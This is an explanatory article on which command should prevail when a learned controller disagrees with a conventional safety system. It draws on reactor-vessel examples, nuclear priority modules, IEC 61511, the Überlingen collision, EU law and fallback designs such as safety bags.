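# When a learned controller and a conventional safety system disagree: which should have the final say, and why

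## What does it mean for two controllers to disagree?

A controller is a device or program, such as a thermostat or an autopilot, that reads measurements from a piece of equipment and sends commands back to it. For most of the history of automation, engineers have written out a controller's rules, and anyone with the documents can work out what such a *conventional controller* will do for a given reading. A *learned controller* instead gets its behaviour from training, on recorded data or by trial and error. It is often a neural network, and nobody can read its rules off the thousands or millions of numbers inside it. A plant, aircraft, vehicle or medical device may run both kinds side by side. When their commands conflict, an *arbiter*, which may be a relay, a piece of software or a person, must determine which command reaches the equipment.

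### Control and protection

Safety engineers separate ordinary control from protection. Ordinary control holds a temperature, level or flow near its target while the plant runs, and companies install it mainly for economic reasons, according to *Control systems*, older guidance from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE). A *protection function* acts only to prevent or limit an accident, so it is idle most of the time. According to Fowler (2022), in *IEC 61508 Viewpoint on System Safety in the Transport Sector*, an overview of the main international standard on functional safety, control keeps the equipment safe while it goes on working, and protection moves it to a safer state even if the work stops.

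Suppose a chemical reaction gives off heat in a steel vessel. Reactants flow in through a feed valve, and cooling water runs through a jacket around the vessel. A learned controller reads the temperature, pressure and flows and sets the cooling valve every few seconds. The vessel also has a *hardwired system*, a conventional system made of fixed circuits or relays with no software that anyone can change in service. Here it is a pressure switch and a relay. Above a set pressure, the switch opens, the relay loses power, and springs push the feed valve shut and the cooling valve fully open. A broken wire has the same effect by design, in line with HSE's recommendation to use actuators that move to the shutdown position when they lose signal or power. Not every protection function is hardwired; the typical system shown in the ILO Encyclopaedia has programmable electronics between the sensor and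 the actuators.

The learned controller in the example is plausible. *AI and Operational Boundaries* (Bye, 2026) describes a machine-learning agent for the chemical industry that controlled the level in a tank where a PID controller, the usual three-term formula, could not. In *Reinforcement Learning-based Control via Y-wise Affine Neural Networks (YANNs)*, Braniff and Tian (2025) trained neural networks to adjust the heat removal of a simulated reactor, which is closer to the vessel in the example. The reactor had to stay below 480 K because a second, strongly heat-releasing reaction sets in above that. A standard learning method broke the limit once in one training trial and nine times in another. A network that started as an exact copy of a conventional control law, and then learned from there, never broke it. Three trials on one simulated reactor are weak evidence of how often such failures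 would happen in a plant, but they show that a learned controller can cross a limit even when its designers have penalised it for doing so.

The shutdown circuit would be needed with any controller, because cooling can fail. In December 2007, in an accident that involved no learned controller, a reactor at T2 Laboratories in Jacksonville, Florida, burst and its contents exploded, killing four people. The US Chemical Safety Board (CSB, 2009) traced the explosion to a runaway reaction that probably resulted from an inadequate cooling system. The explosion came about ten minutes after the first report of a cooling problem, according to the trade magazine EHS Today.

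### Safe states and the two errors

A protection function needs a safe state to move the equipment to. The process-industry standard IEC 61511, as quoted by Schneider Electric, defines a safe state as the "state of the process when safety is achieved". This is circular, so engineers have to name the state for each hazard separately. A more useful definition is a condition in which people judge the hazard to be under control. For over-pressure in the vessel, that means feed shut and cooling fully on. The *conservative output* is whichever of two conflicting commands moves the equipment towards its safe state.

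An arbiter can go wrong in two ways. It can fail to override or shut down when an accident is coming, which is a *missed intervention*. Or it can override or shut down when no accident was coming, a *needless intervention*; engineers call a needless shutdown a spurious trip. Fowler writes the effect of both errors on a safety function as

$$\delta R_{act} = \delta R_{max} - \delta R_{c} - \delta R_{l}$$

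Here $\delta R_{max}$ is the reduction in risk that the safety function would provide if it never failed, $\delta R_{l}$ is the part of that reduction lost when it fails to act, and $\delta R_{c}$ is the risk it adds by acting at the wrong time or in the wrong way. Failing to act only leaves in place some of the danger the equipment already posed, while acting wrongly creates danger that would not exist without the safety function.

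Even $\delta R_{max}$ does not cover all of the original risk, because a function can act on time and still be too weak. AIHA's *CSB* (2026), a news item on the official investigation, reports that a runaway reaction at a caramel-colouring plant in Louisville, Kentucky, killed two workers in November 2024 after the pressure exceeded what the vessel's relief system could handle.

### The four combinations

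In the plain version of the example, the learned controller cannot affect shutdown. It outputs only a valve position, so if it holds the valve at 40% while the pressure switch opens, the springs still shut the system down. The question of authority arises once a designer gives the learned controller a second output, "shut down" or "carry on". This output can combine with the hardwired circuit's in four ways.

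| Learned controller | Hardwired circuit | Shutting down is right if | Carrying on is right if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on | Carry on | a hazard is building that neither one measures, or a shared fault makes the pressure read low | the process is normal, as it is nearly all the time |
| Carry on | Shut down | the cooling has failed and the learned controller has met nothing like it in training | the pressure switch has drifted and now opens at a harmless pressure |
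| Shut down | Carry on | heat is building faster than the cooling can remove it, and the pressure has yet to reach the limit | the readings are unfamiliar to the learned controller but harmless |
| Shut down | Shut down | the pressure really is too high | a shared fault makes the pressure read high |

Suppose the circuit's output is "shut down" and the learned controller's is "carry on". The learned controller may have made no mistake at its own task. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (2026) includes a simulated stirred tank in which fouling slowly blocks the transfer of heat. The cooling valve opens to compensate until it is fully open, and from then on cooling alone cannot hold the temperature. The remedy is to cut the feed, which a controller that can move only the cooling valve cannot do, however well it is trained. The circuit, however,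 receives only one number. If its switch has drifted, the temperature and flow readings that the learned controller also receives may show that nothing is wrong.

The learned controller may also signal danger when the pressure switch does not. A pressure switch responds late, because pressure often rises only after the temperature is out of control. HSE gives the example of an agitator that loses its blades. The shaft keeps turning, but the contents stop mixing, heat reaches the cooling jacket more slowly, and the reaction may run away. A learned controller that has picked up the usual relation between valve position and temperature could flag this while the pressure was still normal. At T2, a few minutes' warning would have been a large share of the time available. But the controller could equally flag a new batch of raw material that behaves oddly and does no harm.

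In the two rows where the outputs agree, both may still be wrong. If the learned controller and the circuit take their pressure readings from the same connection to the vessel, one plugged pipe can give both a false reading, which is a *common-cause failure*. Their agreement is therefore no better evidence than a single reading. Guidance from The 61508 Association (2017), which promotes the standard, lists reducing such failures first among the reasons for keeping a plant's safety system separate from its ordinary control system.

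### Adding a shutdown and cancelling one

The two middle rows of the table correspond to different kinds of authority that a designer could give the learned controller. The designer could let it *add* a shutdown, so that the process stops if either output is "shut down", or *cancel* one, so that the process stops only if both outputs are "shut down".

If the learned controller can only add interventions, the process still stops whenever the circuit alone would have stopped it. Missed interventions therefore cannot increase, provided that the extra wiring leaves the circuit's own path to the valves intact, but needless ones can. If the controller can only cancel interventions, good cancellations remove needless interventions, but each bad cancellation causes a missed intervention where the circuit alone would have stopped the process. In Fowler's equation, a bad addition raises $\delta R_{c}$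 and a bad cancellation raises $\delta R_{l}$.

Letting a learned controller add shutdowns gives it less authority than letting it cancel them. Bye points out that where a traditional safety system runs in parallel, the claim that the plant is safe can rest on that system rather than on the AI. That remains true if the learned controller can only add shutdowns. If it can also cancel them, the claim rests partly on the learned controller. The nuclear regulators of Canada, Britain and the United States write in *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024) that no method yet exists to quantify the failure probability of an AI component. An engineer therefore could not give a defensible estimate of how often a needed shutdown would be missed.

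An AI system with less authority can still do damage. The same regulators describe a hypothetical system that analyses maintenance data for a nuclear plant's turbine and recommends less maintenance. It can't stop anything, but if the turbine then has more needless trips, and the reactor trips after it, this puts undue demand on the reactor's safety systems. A learned controller wired directly to the shutdown circuit could cause the same problem faster.

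### Ways to settle a conflict

Under *fixed priority*, one source outranks the other whatever the commands are. *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark* (Rosenthal, 2026) cites a ventilation design by Nogueira and Skogestad in which language models run individual control loops. A preset order of priority resolves every conflict between constraints, regardless of what the models output. Existing rules in several industries set such an order.

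If the *most conservative command wins*, it doesn't matter which system issued it. In the vessel, a shutdown request from the learned controller would take effect under this rule, but not if the hardwired circuit had fixed priority.

*Voting* needs at least three channels to break a tie. HSE mentions two-out-of-three voting among sensors, where one faulty sensor can neither cause a shutdown nor prevent one. If the channels share a weakness, however, more than one can fail at the same time and the faulty channels can outvote the working one.

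In *switching*, the learned controller stays in charge while certain conditions hold. When they no longer hold, control passes to a *fallback controller*, a simpler one that engineers have verified. The fallback need not perform as well as the learned controller. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes switching as separating capability from authority, meaning that the learned controller proposes actions but its power to affect the physical system stays conditional. Working out when to switch takes some mathematics, since a handover that comes too late is useless.

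A *safety filter* changes an unsafe command as little as possible, without handing control to another system. For example, if a learned controller sets the cooling valve to 20%, the filter might change the setting to 35%. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) distinguishes filters from shields, which reject an unsafe command outright or substitute another.

Designers mix these methods freely. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026) describes a common pattern in which a gate admits, modifies or rejects each proposed action and passes control to a certified fallback after a rejection. Rosenthal built a gate of this kind for a simulated distillation column, where a language model proposes new purity targets every five minutes. The gate simulates the column 30 minutes ahead under the proposed targets and checks nine constraints. If any is violated, it blocks the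 proposal and restores the last targets it accepted. Of 590 interventions in one set of runs, 534 occurred because the column's specification was set exactly at a safety limit. Some of the blocked proposals were still harmful, so not all 534 were false alarms. But the result shows that how often an arbiter intervenes can depend heavily on where people set the limit, not just on how good the learned controller is.

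A *learned arbiter* is a second trained model that chooses between the two controllers' commands. It might detect that a pressure switch has drifted when a fixed rule would act on the faulty reading. But the original problem then recurs, because someone must decide how far to trust the arbiter.

The remaining option is a *human decision*. HSE typically assumes that an operator of a well-designed system fails to take the correct action one time in ten, or one in a hundred at best. With ten minutes to respond, as at T2, the operator also has to notice and understand the conflict before deciding.

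### Equipment that can stop and equipment that cannot

Disagreements between controllers are simpler to handle when stopping is safe. A system is *fail-safe* if a fault sends it to its safe state, and for much machinery that state is power off. Pilz, a safety equipment maker, says cutting power is the right choice wherever it removes the hazard, but warns that a hard stop can create new hazards.

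The pressure vessel is a more complicated case than it looks because it may need both passive and active protection. HSE distinguishes passive protective actions, such as isolating the plant or removing power, from active ones that have to continue, such as emergency cooling or injecting a chemical that stops the reaction. A spring alone can shut the feed valve, but removing the heat already in the vessel takes water, and usually a pump and electricity to drive it. A shutdown that also cut power to the cooling pump could cause the accident it was meant to prevent.

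An aircraft in flight cannot stop, so it has to be *fail-operational*, meaning that its control system must keep flying it after a fault, if necessary less well. A fallback that overrules a learned controller must therefore be able to fly the aircraft, possibly from an awkward attitude and with the same bad sensor. It can also be hard to tell which command is more conservative. Caution usually means nose up near the ground, but it means nose down near a stall, and an aircraft can be low and close to a stall at the same time.

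## Which rules already decide whose command wins?

Engineers had to rank conflicting commands long before learned controllers existed. In a nuclear plant, an operator's workstation, an automatic controller and a protection system may all send commands to the same pump. In a cockpit, a pilot may hear one instruction from an air traffic controller and the opposite one from a collision-avoidance system. Some of the resulting rules set an order of precedence, so people can tell in advance which command will take effect. Other rules require only a backup or a human overseer, and the designer must still decide what happens when it disagrees with the controller. Most rules for learned components are of this second kind.

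### The nuclear priority module

A *priority module* is a device or block of software that receives all the commands meant for a piece of safety equipment, whether from safety systems or ordinary ones, and passes on only the one with the highest priority. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) described the module in interim guidance for its reviewers. The latest revision, *DI&C-ISG-04* (2009), states that safety-related commands that move equipment towards a safe state "must always have the highest priority and must override all other commands".

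A command's priority depends on what it does as well as where it comes from. A command from a safety system has lower priority, and other commands may override it, if it only cancels a move to the safe state and supports no safety function of its own. This distinction between starting a shutdown and cancelling one applies even to equipment built to nuclear safety standards.

NRC seems to have settled on this wording late. Its July 2007 draft, *Highly-Integrated Control Rooms* (2007), gave the highest priority to any safety-related command from a protection system. The version NRC issued two months later gave that priority to safety-related commands towards a safe state. The change matters if a protection system fails and drives a valve the wrong way, because under the draft the faulty command could have outranked a correct one from a backup.

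The module must meet every requirement for safety equipment. Many plants have a backup protection system of a different design, in case one software fault disables every copy of the main system. The NRC wants the backup's commands to join the circuit downstream of the main digital system, through a module that does not rely on software vulnerable to the same fault. It also asks applicants to test the module's design with every possible combination of inputs. If the module's response depends on past conditions, the tests should also cover every possible sequence, and applicants must justify leaving any out.

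Such a test is feasible only for a simple device. A module with two sources, each with one "open" wire and one "close" wire, has four inputs and so sixteen combinations. A neural network that reads ten sensors, each with 4,096 possible values, has about $10^{36}$. A learned controller could supply one of the commands that a priority module ranks, but a learned arbiter could not pass the NRC's test for the module.

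NRC also limits what equipment outside the safety system may do. An ordinary workstation can operate safety equipment only through the priority module, and should have no effect while that equipment is performing its safety function. The workstation should not be able to suppress a safety function, and may bypass one only if the safety system has determined that this is acceptable. Once a safety function is complete, a command from outside may reset it, but only if the safety system has all the information and logic it needs to establish that the function is complete. If that takes an operator's judgement, a reset from outside is not acceptable, because nothing would prevent a mistaken or accidental one. NRC wrote these limits for operators' workstations, but a learned controller in a plant's ordinary control system would be in much the same position.

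Some components have no single safe state. NRC's example is a containment isolation valve in an auxiliary feedwater line, which carries emergency water to the steam generators that remove heat from the reactor. The containment is the sealed building around the reactor. The valve has to be open when the reactor needs that water for cooling, and closed when the priority is to seal the line or to stop feeding a damaged steam generator. NRC says it is not obvious how a backup system's commands should rank against the others for such a valve. Its guidance leaves the order to the plant's designers, who should explain their reasoning in detail so that specialists in the system concerned can review it.

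NRC's status list, *Interim Staff Guidance Associated with Digital Instrumentation & Controls*, shows the interim guidance as closed and incorporated into Revision 4 of Regulatory Guide 1.152. NRC issued that revision on 25 July 2023 with a notice, *Criteria for Programmable Digital Devices in Safety-Related Systems of Nuclear Power Plants* (2023), which states that plant operators do not have to comply with the guide. The guide endorses, with some exceptions, a 2016 standard from the engineering body IEEE. In the February 2023 draft of the guide, NRC cites that standard's clause on ranking commands from safety and non-safety devices, and adds that designers should look for new hazards that the extra connections might create.

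The NRC accepts this order of precedence but does not require it, and a company may propose another if it can justify it. Some underlying rules are binding. US regulations require new plants to meet an older IEEE standard, under which a protective action must run to completion once it starts. They also limit the connections between protection and control systems so that safety is not significantly impaired.

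### Two schemes in a Westinghouse patent

*Apparatus and method for prioritization of multiple commands* (Lang, 1998), an expired US patent (number 5745539), gives the wire-by-wire logic of a priority module for a component that takes commands from two subsystems. Each subsystem has an "open" wire and a "close" wire, so it can send either command or nothing. A faulty subsystem may also send both at once, which Lang calls an ambiguous command. In one of the patent's two schemes, subsystem A has priority over subsystem B, and in the other they have equal priority.

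| Subsystem A | Subsystem B | Result if A outranks B | Result if they are equals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | Open | Open | Open |
| Open | Close | Open | The safe-state command |
| Close | Open | Close | The safe-state command |
| Nothing | Close | Close | Close |
| Both at once | Close | Close | Close |
| Both at once | Both at once | No command; the component stays as it is | No command; the component stays as it is |

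Lang illustrates the ranked scheme with a damper that controls ventilation in a compartment of the containment. An ordinary subsystem opens and closes the damper to regulate temperature. A safety-grade subsystem measures the containment pressure and sends "close" if the pressure exceeds a limit. It cannot send "open". At normal pressure it sends nothing, and the ordinary subsystem controls the damper.

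That detail determines how much authority the lower-ranked subsystem has. Suppose a learned controller regulates the temperature. It can close the damper at any time, because the safety-grade subsystem never sends a competing "open" command, but it cannot keep the damper open against a safety signal. It can therefore add a protective action but not cancel one. If the safety-grade subsystem sent "open" at normal pressure, it would also overrule a learned controller that tried to close the damper after detecting a problem early. Under fixed priority, a lower-ranked system can act on an early warning only if the higher-ranked system sends no command when it detects no problem.

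Lang illustrates the scheme between equals with a valve that protects an emergency injection pump. The pump can burn out if it runs with too little flow, so the valve opens to let its output circulate. Two subsystems, each with its own flow meter, check whether the flow is below the threshold. If one commands "open" and the other "close", the valve opens and the logic enables manual control so that an operator can take over. "Open" is treated as the safe state because it saves the pump. Presumably it also diverts some water from the reactor, so the rule puts the risk of pump burnout ahead of the risk of reduced flow to the reactor.

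Lang's equals implement the same algorithm on processors from different manufacturers, with software in different languages, so a conflict between them suggests that something has failed. A learned controller and a conventional one implement different algorithms, so they could disagree often even when neither has failed. Under the scheme for equals, each disagreement would send the component to its safe state, often needlessly.

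### Why process plants separate control from shutdown

In the process industry, precedence depends more on how the systems are wired than on a ranking of commands. IEC 61511 (second edition, 2016, amended 2017) is the international standard for safety systems in chemical plants, refineries and similar facilities. It calls the ordinary controls the basic process control system and the shutdown system the safety instrumented system. Unless the ordinary controls also meet the standard, they must be separate and independent enough not to compromise the shutdown system.

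The main reason is that a failure of ordinary control is often what makes a shutdown necessary. Suppose the controls fail dangerously $f_c$ times a year, the shutdown system fails to respond with probability $p$, and a fraction $\beta$ of the control failures also disable the shutdown system because the two share a part. The yearly rate of accidents from this source is then

$$f_{acc} = f_c\,[\beta + (1-\beta)\,p]$$

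Suppose a control system fails dangerously once every ten years, and its shutdown system fails one time in a hundred. If the two share no parts, one accident is expected every 1,000 years. If a tenth of the control failures also disable the shutdown system, one is expected about every 92 years. Making the shutdown system ten times more reliable would then lengthen the interval only to about 99 years, because nearly all the remaining accidents come from failures of the shared parts.

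IEC 61511 also limits how reliable a designer may assume ordinary controls to be. Unless the controls meet the standard, the designer must assume that they fail dangerously at least once in 100,000 hours, or about eleven years. If they serve as a layer of protection, the designer may claim at most a tenfold reduction in risk. Both limits suit a learned controller, whose failure rate nobody can estimate well. But the controller could still fail more often than once in eleven years, and the shutdown system would then have to act more often than its designers had planned for.

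Separation also makes control systems easier to change. Engineers often adjust ordinary controls, and they may retrain a learned controller every few months. If the shutdown system has its own sensors, logic and valves, they can usually make these changes without proving again that the shutdown system works. They still have to check whether a change creates a new hazard or means the shutdown system will need to act more often.

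These rules don't rank individual commands, but the effect is similar. In the pressure vessel, no output from the learned controller can hold the feed valve open once the pressure switch has acted. IEC 61511 also requires the shutdown system to keep the process in its safe state until someone resets it, unless the plant's written safety requirements specify otherwise. A learned controller therefore cannot restart the feed just because the pressure has fallen. The standard lets the control and shutdown systems share some equipment if an analysis shows that the overall risk is acceptable, but that would be hard to show for a learned controller.

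### The collision over Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Bashkirian Airlines Tupolev Tu-154 and a DHL Boeing 757 collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board. Both had been flying at 36,000 feet on crossing courses, and both carried TCAS, a system that detects nearby aircraft through their radio transponders and advises pilots to climb or descend. When two aircraft with TCAS risk colliding, their systems coordinate the advice so that one climbs and the other descends.

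An air traffic controller in Zurich, who was covering two workstations alone, noticed the conflict late and told the Tupolev to descend. About seven seconds later, TCAS advised the Tupolev's crew to climb and the Boeing's crew to descend. The Boeing's crew followed the advice, but the Tupolev's crew had already begun descending on the controller's instruction and continued to descend. The controller did not know what TCAS had advised and repeated his instruction. The aircraft collided at about 34,900 feet.

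Both commands to the Tupolev were defensible. It had descended about 1,100 feet by the time of the collision, so it would probably have passed beneath the Boeing if the Boeing had stayed level. If both crews had followed TCAS, the aircraft would have moved apart. They collided because one crew obeyed TCAS and the other obeyed the air traffic controller. A rule known to both crews about which source to obey would probably have prevented the collision, whichever source it put first.

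The crews had no such ranking. Germany's air accident investigation bureau, the BFU, reported in 2004 that the international rules, and the national and company procedures based on them, were incomplete and partly contradictory. The Tupolev's operations manual put the controller's instructions first among the means of avoiding a collision and treated TCAS as an additional aid. The same conflict had already arisen in January 2001, when two Japan Airlines aircraft narrowly missed each other after one captain followed a controller's instruction to descend against TCAS advice to climb. Violent manoeuvring injured about 100 people.

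In 2003 the International Civil Aviation Organization, a United Nations agency, stated explicitly that a pilot must follow TCAS advice even if it conflicts with an air traffic controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. Once the pilot reports the advice, the controller may not try to change the aircraft's path until the pilot reports that the conflict is over. Warnings of a stall, wind shear or the ground ahead rank above TCAS advice.

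This rule gives an automatic system precedence over a person because TCAS in one aircraft coordinates directly with TCAS in the other, while the controller has to work through radar and radio, with a delay. The case for it doesn't depend on automatic systems making better decisions, or on one command being more conservative, since climbing and descending were equally cautious at 36,000 feet. When there is no safe state to fall back on, a rule can still prevent harm by making sure everyone follows the same source.

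### Learned components under a fixed order

Few rules state whether a learned component's commands take precedence over others. The clearest is F3269, an aircraft standard from the US-based standards body ASTM International. It first appeared in 2017 for unmanned aircraft, and the 2021 edition covers aircraft systems more generally. It applies to any function too complex to verify by the usual methods, such as a neural network. If a simple monitor detects that a limit is near, a verified fallback takes over, and the complex function cannot block the switch. F3269 is voluntary, and a manufacturer can rely on it for certification only if the aviation authority accepts it.

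European machinery law sets some of the priorities between commands for all machines, whether or not they use learning. Under the Machinery Directive of 2006, a machine's stop control has priority over its start controls, and the operating mode a user selects overrides all other modes except the emergency stop. Regulation (EU) 2023/1230, which replaces the directive from 20 January 2027, keeps both rules. As in NRC's guidance, the ranking depends on what the command does. If a learned controller commanded a press to start and someone operated the stop control, the stop command would take priority.

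The regulation adds provisions for control systems whose behaviour evolves. These systems must not make a machine act outside its defined task and movement space, and it must be possible to correct the machine at all times. An independent body must assess safety components that perform a safety function through self-evolving, machine-learned behaviour. It is less clear whether a network that stopped learning before the machine left the factory counts as self-evolving. These provisions limit a learned controller, but they do not establish whether its command or a conventional controller's prevails when both are within those limits.

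### Learned components under a duty of backup or oversight

The 2024 paper on AI by the nuclear regulators of Canada (CNSC), Britain (ONR) and the United States (NRC) goes furthest in supporting a conventional backup, but it has no legal force. The regulators state that its principles are neither requirements nor guidance, and that if one of them accepts a use of AI, the others need not.

The regulators sort uses of AI by two questions: how serious a failure would be, and how much the AI does without people. The most demanding combination is serious failure with high autonomy, and their examples include control and protection algorithms optimised by AI. People may have no time to check such a system's output before it takes effect, so either the AI has to work properly or a more robust system has to limit the damage when it does not. For many applications, the regulators suggest pairing AI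 with the simplest possible technology so that unknown failures of the AI do not cause harm.

This implies that the simple system can intervene against the AI, but the regulators do not rank the two systems' commands. They acknowledge that in some uses conventional technology may be unable to intervene in time to prevent the consequences, and that some failures would be so serious that AI would be very hard to justify. They would tolerate other failures where the benefit clearly outweighs them. Their example is a robot that handles hazardous material in a sealed glove box, where the risk of damaging the box may be negligible compared with the radiation dose that workers avoid.

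The regulators suggest existing standards as a starting point, including the IEEE standard that NRC endorses for digital safety equipment. A learned controller outside the safety system could count as another source of lower-ranked commands under that framework. One inside the safety system would face a stricter requirement, because NRC's 2023 draft guide calls for safety equipment to be predictable, meaning that engineers can determine its output from known relationships between the state of the system and the required response. A network that no longer learns will give the same output for the same input, but engineers cannot tell from that alone what it will do with an input they have never tried.

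Outside the nuclear industry, the standards bodies ISO and IEC published a technical report on AI and functional safety, ISO/IEC TR 5469, in January 2024. It classifies AI partly by its role, from a component that makes safety decisions to one so well isolated that it cannot affect safety. The pressure vessel's learned cooling controller falls between these, because poor control could make shutdowns more frequent. The report's protective measures include a conventional supervisor that keeps the AI's output within limits and a switch to a backup without AI. The report contains no requirements, so a designer can adopt either measure, or neither, and still be consistent with it. Its planned successor, the technical specification ISO/IEC TS 22440, has a part devoted to requirements but was still in draft in 2025.

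The EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is binding law in force since August 2024, but its duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. High-risk systems include AI used as a safety component in road traffic or in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. Article 14 requires that these systems be designed so that people can oversee them, disregard or override their output, and halt them in a safe state with a stop button or something similar. Under Article 15, developers may achieve robustness through redundancy, such as backup or fail-safe plans.

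The right to override applies to the AI's output. The Act does not settle a dispute between the overseer and a conventional protection system, or between the AI and its backup. Suppose a water company's learned controller has a stop button and a conventional backup. The backup is shutting down the pumps, but an operator judges that a pressure alarm is false and wants them to keep running. The company could comply with both articles and still need its own rule for whether the pumps stop.

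## Why let the conventional controller win?

Where the rules don't specify which controller has priority, designers usually let the conventional controller overrule the learned one, for four main reasons. A simple controller is easier to verify. Nobody can yet state with confidence how often a learned one fails. An accident is usually worse than a needless stop. And if the conventional controller can always override the learned one, the *safety case* (the documented argument that a system is safe enough to operate) can depend on the conventional controller alone. These reasons are generally stronger for a pressure vessel than for a car in traffic.

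### A simple controller can be checked

The best-known version of this argument is older than most learned controllers. Sha (2001), in *Using simplicity to control complexity*, began with the observations that complex software is harder to make reliable, that the last few bugs take the most work to find, and that budgets run out. He modelled the chance that a program gets through a mission without failing as

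$$R = e^{-C/E}$$

where $C$ is the program's complexity and $E$ is the effort its developers spend on it, in suitable units.

Under this model, splitting development effort among several versions of a complex program can make failure more likely than putting it all into one. Suppose the program has a complexity of 1 and its developers have a total effort of 10. A single version fails in about 9.5% of missions. If the developers split the effort equally among three versions, each fails in about 26%, and a majority vote among them fails in about 17%, even if the versions fail independently. A program a tenth as complex, developed with an effort of 2, fails in about 5% of missions.

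Sha therefore proposed keeping the complex program for its performance and adding a simple one that can recover from its mistakes. In one of his examples, a fast, unverified program sorts a list, and then a slow, verified program sorts the result. The second pass takes little time if the list is already in order, and corrects the list if it isn't. Unlike the slow sorting program, which can wait for the fast one to finish, a simple controller has to take over while recovery is still possible, so the system needs a rule for when to switch.

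A neural network is harder to verify than conventional software, even a long program. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a study by a British safety consultancy for the nuclear regulator ONR, explains why. In conventional software, engineers can trace each requirement to the part of the design that meets it. A trained network has no such parts, and its training data in effect serve as its specification. Engineers also can't correct one error at a time, because retraining changes the network's behaviour on every input and may introduce new errors. Winther and Fredriksen (2025), in *Safe AI vs Safe use of AI*, add that formal proof is not yet practical for networks with large numbers of parameters.

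But a proof covers only the specification and the model behind it. In the sorting example, if the fast program loses an item, the slow program will sort the remaining items correctly, as its developers proved it would, but the list will still be wrong. In the pressure vessel, engineers could prove that the feed valve closes whenever the pressure switch opens, but their proof wouldn't cover a plugged pipe between the vessel and the switch, or a pressure limit that is too high for the reaction. Rushby, in *On the reliability of Monitored Systems*, addresses this by defining "perfect" software as software that will never fail in operation, however long it runs. He judges failure against the safety claims for the whole system, because the written specification may be flawed. A proof is good evidence that software is perfect in this sense, but doesn't guarantee it.

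There may also be no simple controller to fall back on. Adelard points out that companies use AI mostly for tasks that nobody can specify completely, since otherwise they would use conventional software. A conventional backup for the same task is therefore unlikely to exist, and Adelard expects control to usually pass to a person instead. Winther and Fredriksen are more optimistic, suggesting that a car could follow a cable under the road to stay in its lane, and use radar or lidar (laser ranging) with a few simple rules to avoid collisions. This is not much help on today's roads, and they accept that AI may be the only realistic option for autonomous driving.

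However, a fallback only has to reach a safe state, not do the same job as the learned controller. A spring is enough for the vessel's feed valve, but a car on a motorway has to find somewhere safe to stop, which is much of what makes driving hard.

### Nobody can say how often a learned controller fails

If a controller passes $n$ tests without a failure, and the tests are a random sample of the situations it will meet in service, an engineer can be 95% confident that it fails in fewer than about $3/n$ of such situations. Supporting a failure probability of 0.001 takes about 3,000 tests, and supporting 0.00001 takes about 300,000. Supporting a rate of one failure in a billion hours, a target familiar from passenger aircraft, would take three billion hours of failure-free operation, or about 340,000 years. Winther and Fredriksen cite two papers from 1993 that ruled out testing alone as a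 way to justify critical software.

With conventional software, engineers can supplement tests by reasoning about the code. They test the values at which the program should change its behaviour and infer that it behaves predictably in between. Adelard warns that this inference fails for many learned components, which can go wrong far from any boundary a tester would think to try. Test results also apply only to the version tested. Even changing the order of the training data can change a network significantly, so the network must be tested again after each retraining. And if conditions in the plant drift away from those in the training data, the old results become a less reliable guide to current performance.

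Some networks produce a confidence value with each output, but Adelard found little evidence that these values correspond to the probability of being right, and advises against relying on them in operation. The study concludes that for all but the simplest applications, an AI component cannot currently achieve the reliability of conventional software. Its closing summary makes the weaker claim that nobody can show that it does. The evidence supports only the weaker claim, because a failure rate that is unknown might be low.

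A low failure rate would still not settle which system should win a disagreement. Suppose that dangerous over-pressure occurs in the vessel once in ten years, and that a drifting switch trips the circuit needlessly once a year. In a decade the circuit would trip eleven times, ten of them needlessly. A learned controller that always output "carry on" would be right in ten of the eleven disagreements without any skill. So being right more often than the circuit when they disagree does not qualify a learned controller to cancel the circuit's trips. We would need to know what it does when the vessel is about to burst, and that happens too rarely in service to test it.

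### An accident usually costs more than a needless stop

In the same example, obeying every trip causes ten needless stops in a decade and prevents one burst vessel. That is worthwhile if the accident would cost more than ten times as much as a stop, as it surely would for a vessel full of hot reactants.

Another reason Winther and Fredriksen prefer needless stops is that reliability problems usually require much less rigorous assurance than safety problems. If the AI behaves oddly and conventional safety functions catch it, the owner has a reliability problem instead of a safety problem. In their example, AI runs a car's adaptive cruise control and a separate system prevents collisions. If the cruise control misjudges a gap, the collision system brakes, so the manufacturer would need strong evidence for the collision system but could accept weaker evidence for the cruise control. This suits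 learned controllers well because their developers lack strong evidence for them.

Developers can build the same preference into the learned component. Adelard gives the example of a facial recognition system for site access, which developers could tune to deny access when a match is uncertain.

This argument depends on the stop being safe. If the collision system in the example brakes hard on a motorway for no reason, the car behind may hit it, which turns the reliability problem back into a safety problem. This is the added risk $\delta R_{c}$ in Fowler's equation.

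Needless stops can also matter where stopping is safe, as in the nuclear regulators' turbine example. A learned component might detect faults earlier than conventional software, reducing the stress on other protection systems. But Adelard warns that more needless stops could cancel that benefit.

### Safety bags

Winther and Fredriksen, of Norway's Institute for Energy Technology, mainly recommend spending less effort on making AI safe and more on using it safely. They favour *safety-bag* designs, in which the rest of the system prevents an AI failure from creating a hazard, so nobody has to know how the AI works inside. They describe two ways of adding a learned controller to an existing plant.

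In one case, the plant already has an independent shutdown system, as the pressure vessel does. The old control logic stays in place beside the learned controller. In every cycle of the control loop, a monitor checks the state of the plant and selects which of the two will have control in the next cycle. If the learned controller is taking the plant towards a shutdown, the old logic takes over and may prevent it. The monitor mainly avoids needless shutdowns, since the shutdown system still provides the protection. The owner therefore has to show only that neither the AI nor the monitor can interfere with the shutdown system. Winther and Fredriksen conclude that the AI could even go on learning in service, because the safety case includes no assumptions about its behaviour.

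Like any change to a plant's ordinary controls, a learned controller might make the shutdown system act more often, and accidents would rise in proportion. The monitor therefore does have some part in safety, and the owner needs a limit on the number of upsets that get past it.

The other design is for a plant without an independent shutdown system, where the old control logic was responsible for safety. The owner must then establish three things:

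- The monitor detects that the plant has left its permitted bounds, and hands control to the old logic before the plant becomes unsafe.
- The old logic can avoid an unsafe state from the point at which it takes over.
- Neither the AI nor the monitor can make the old logic fail.

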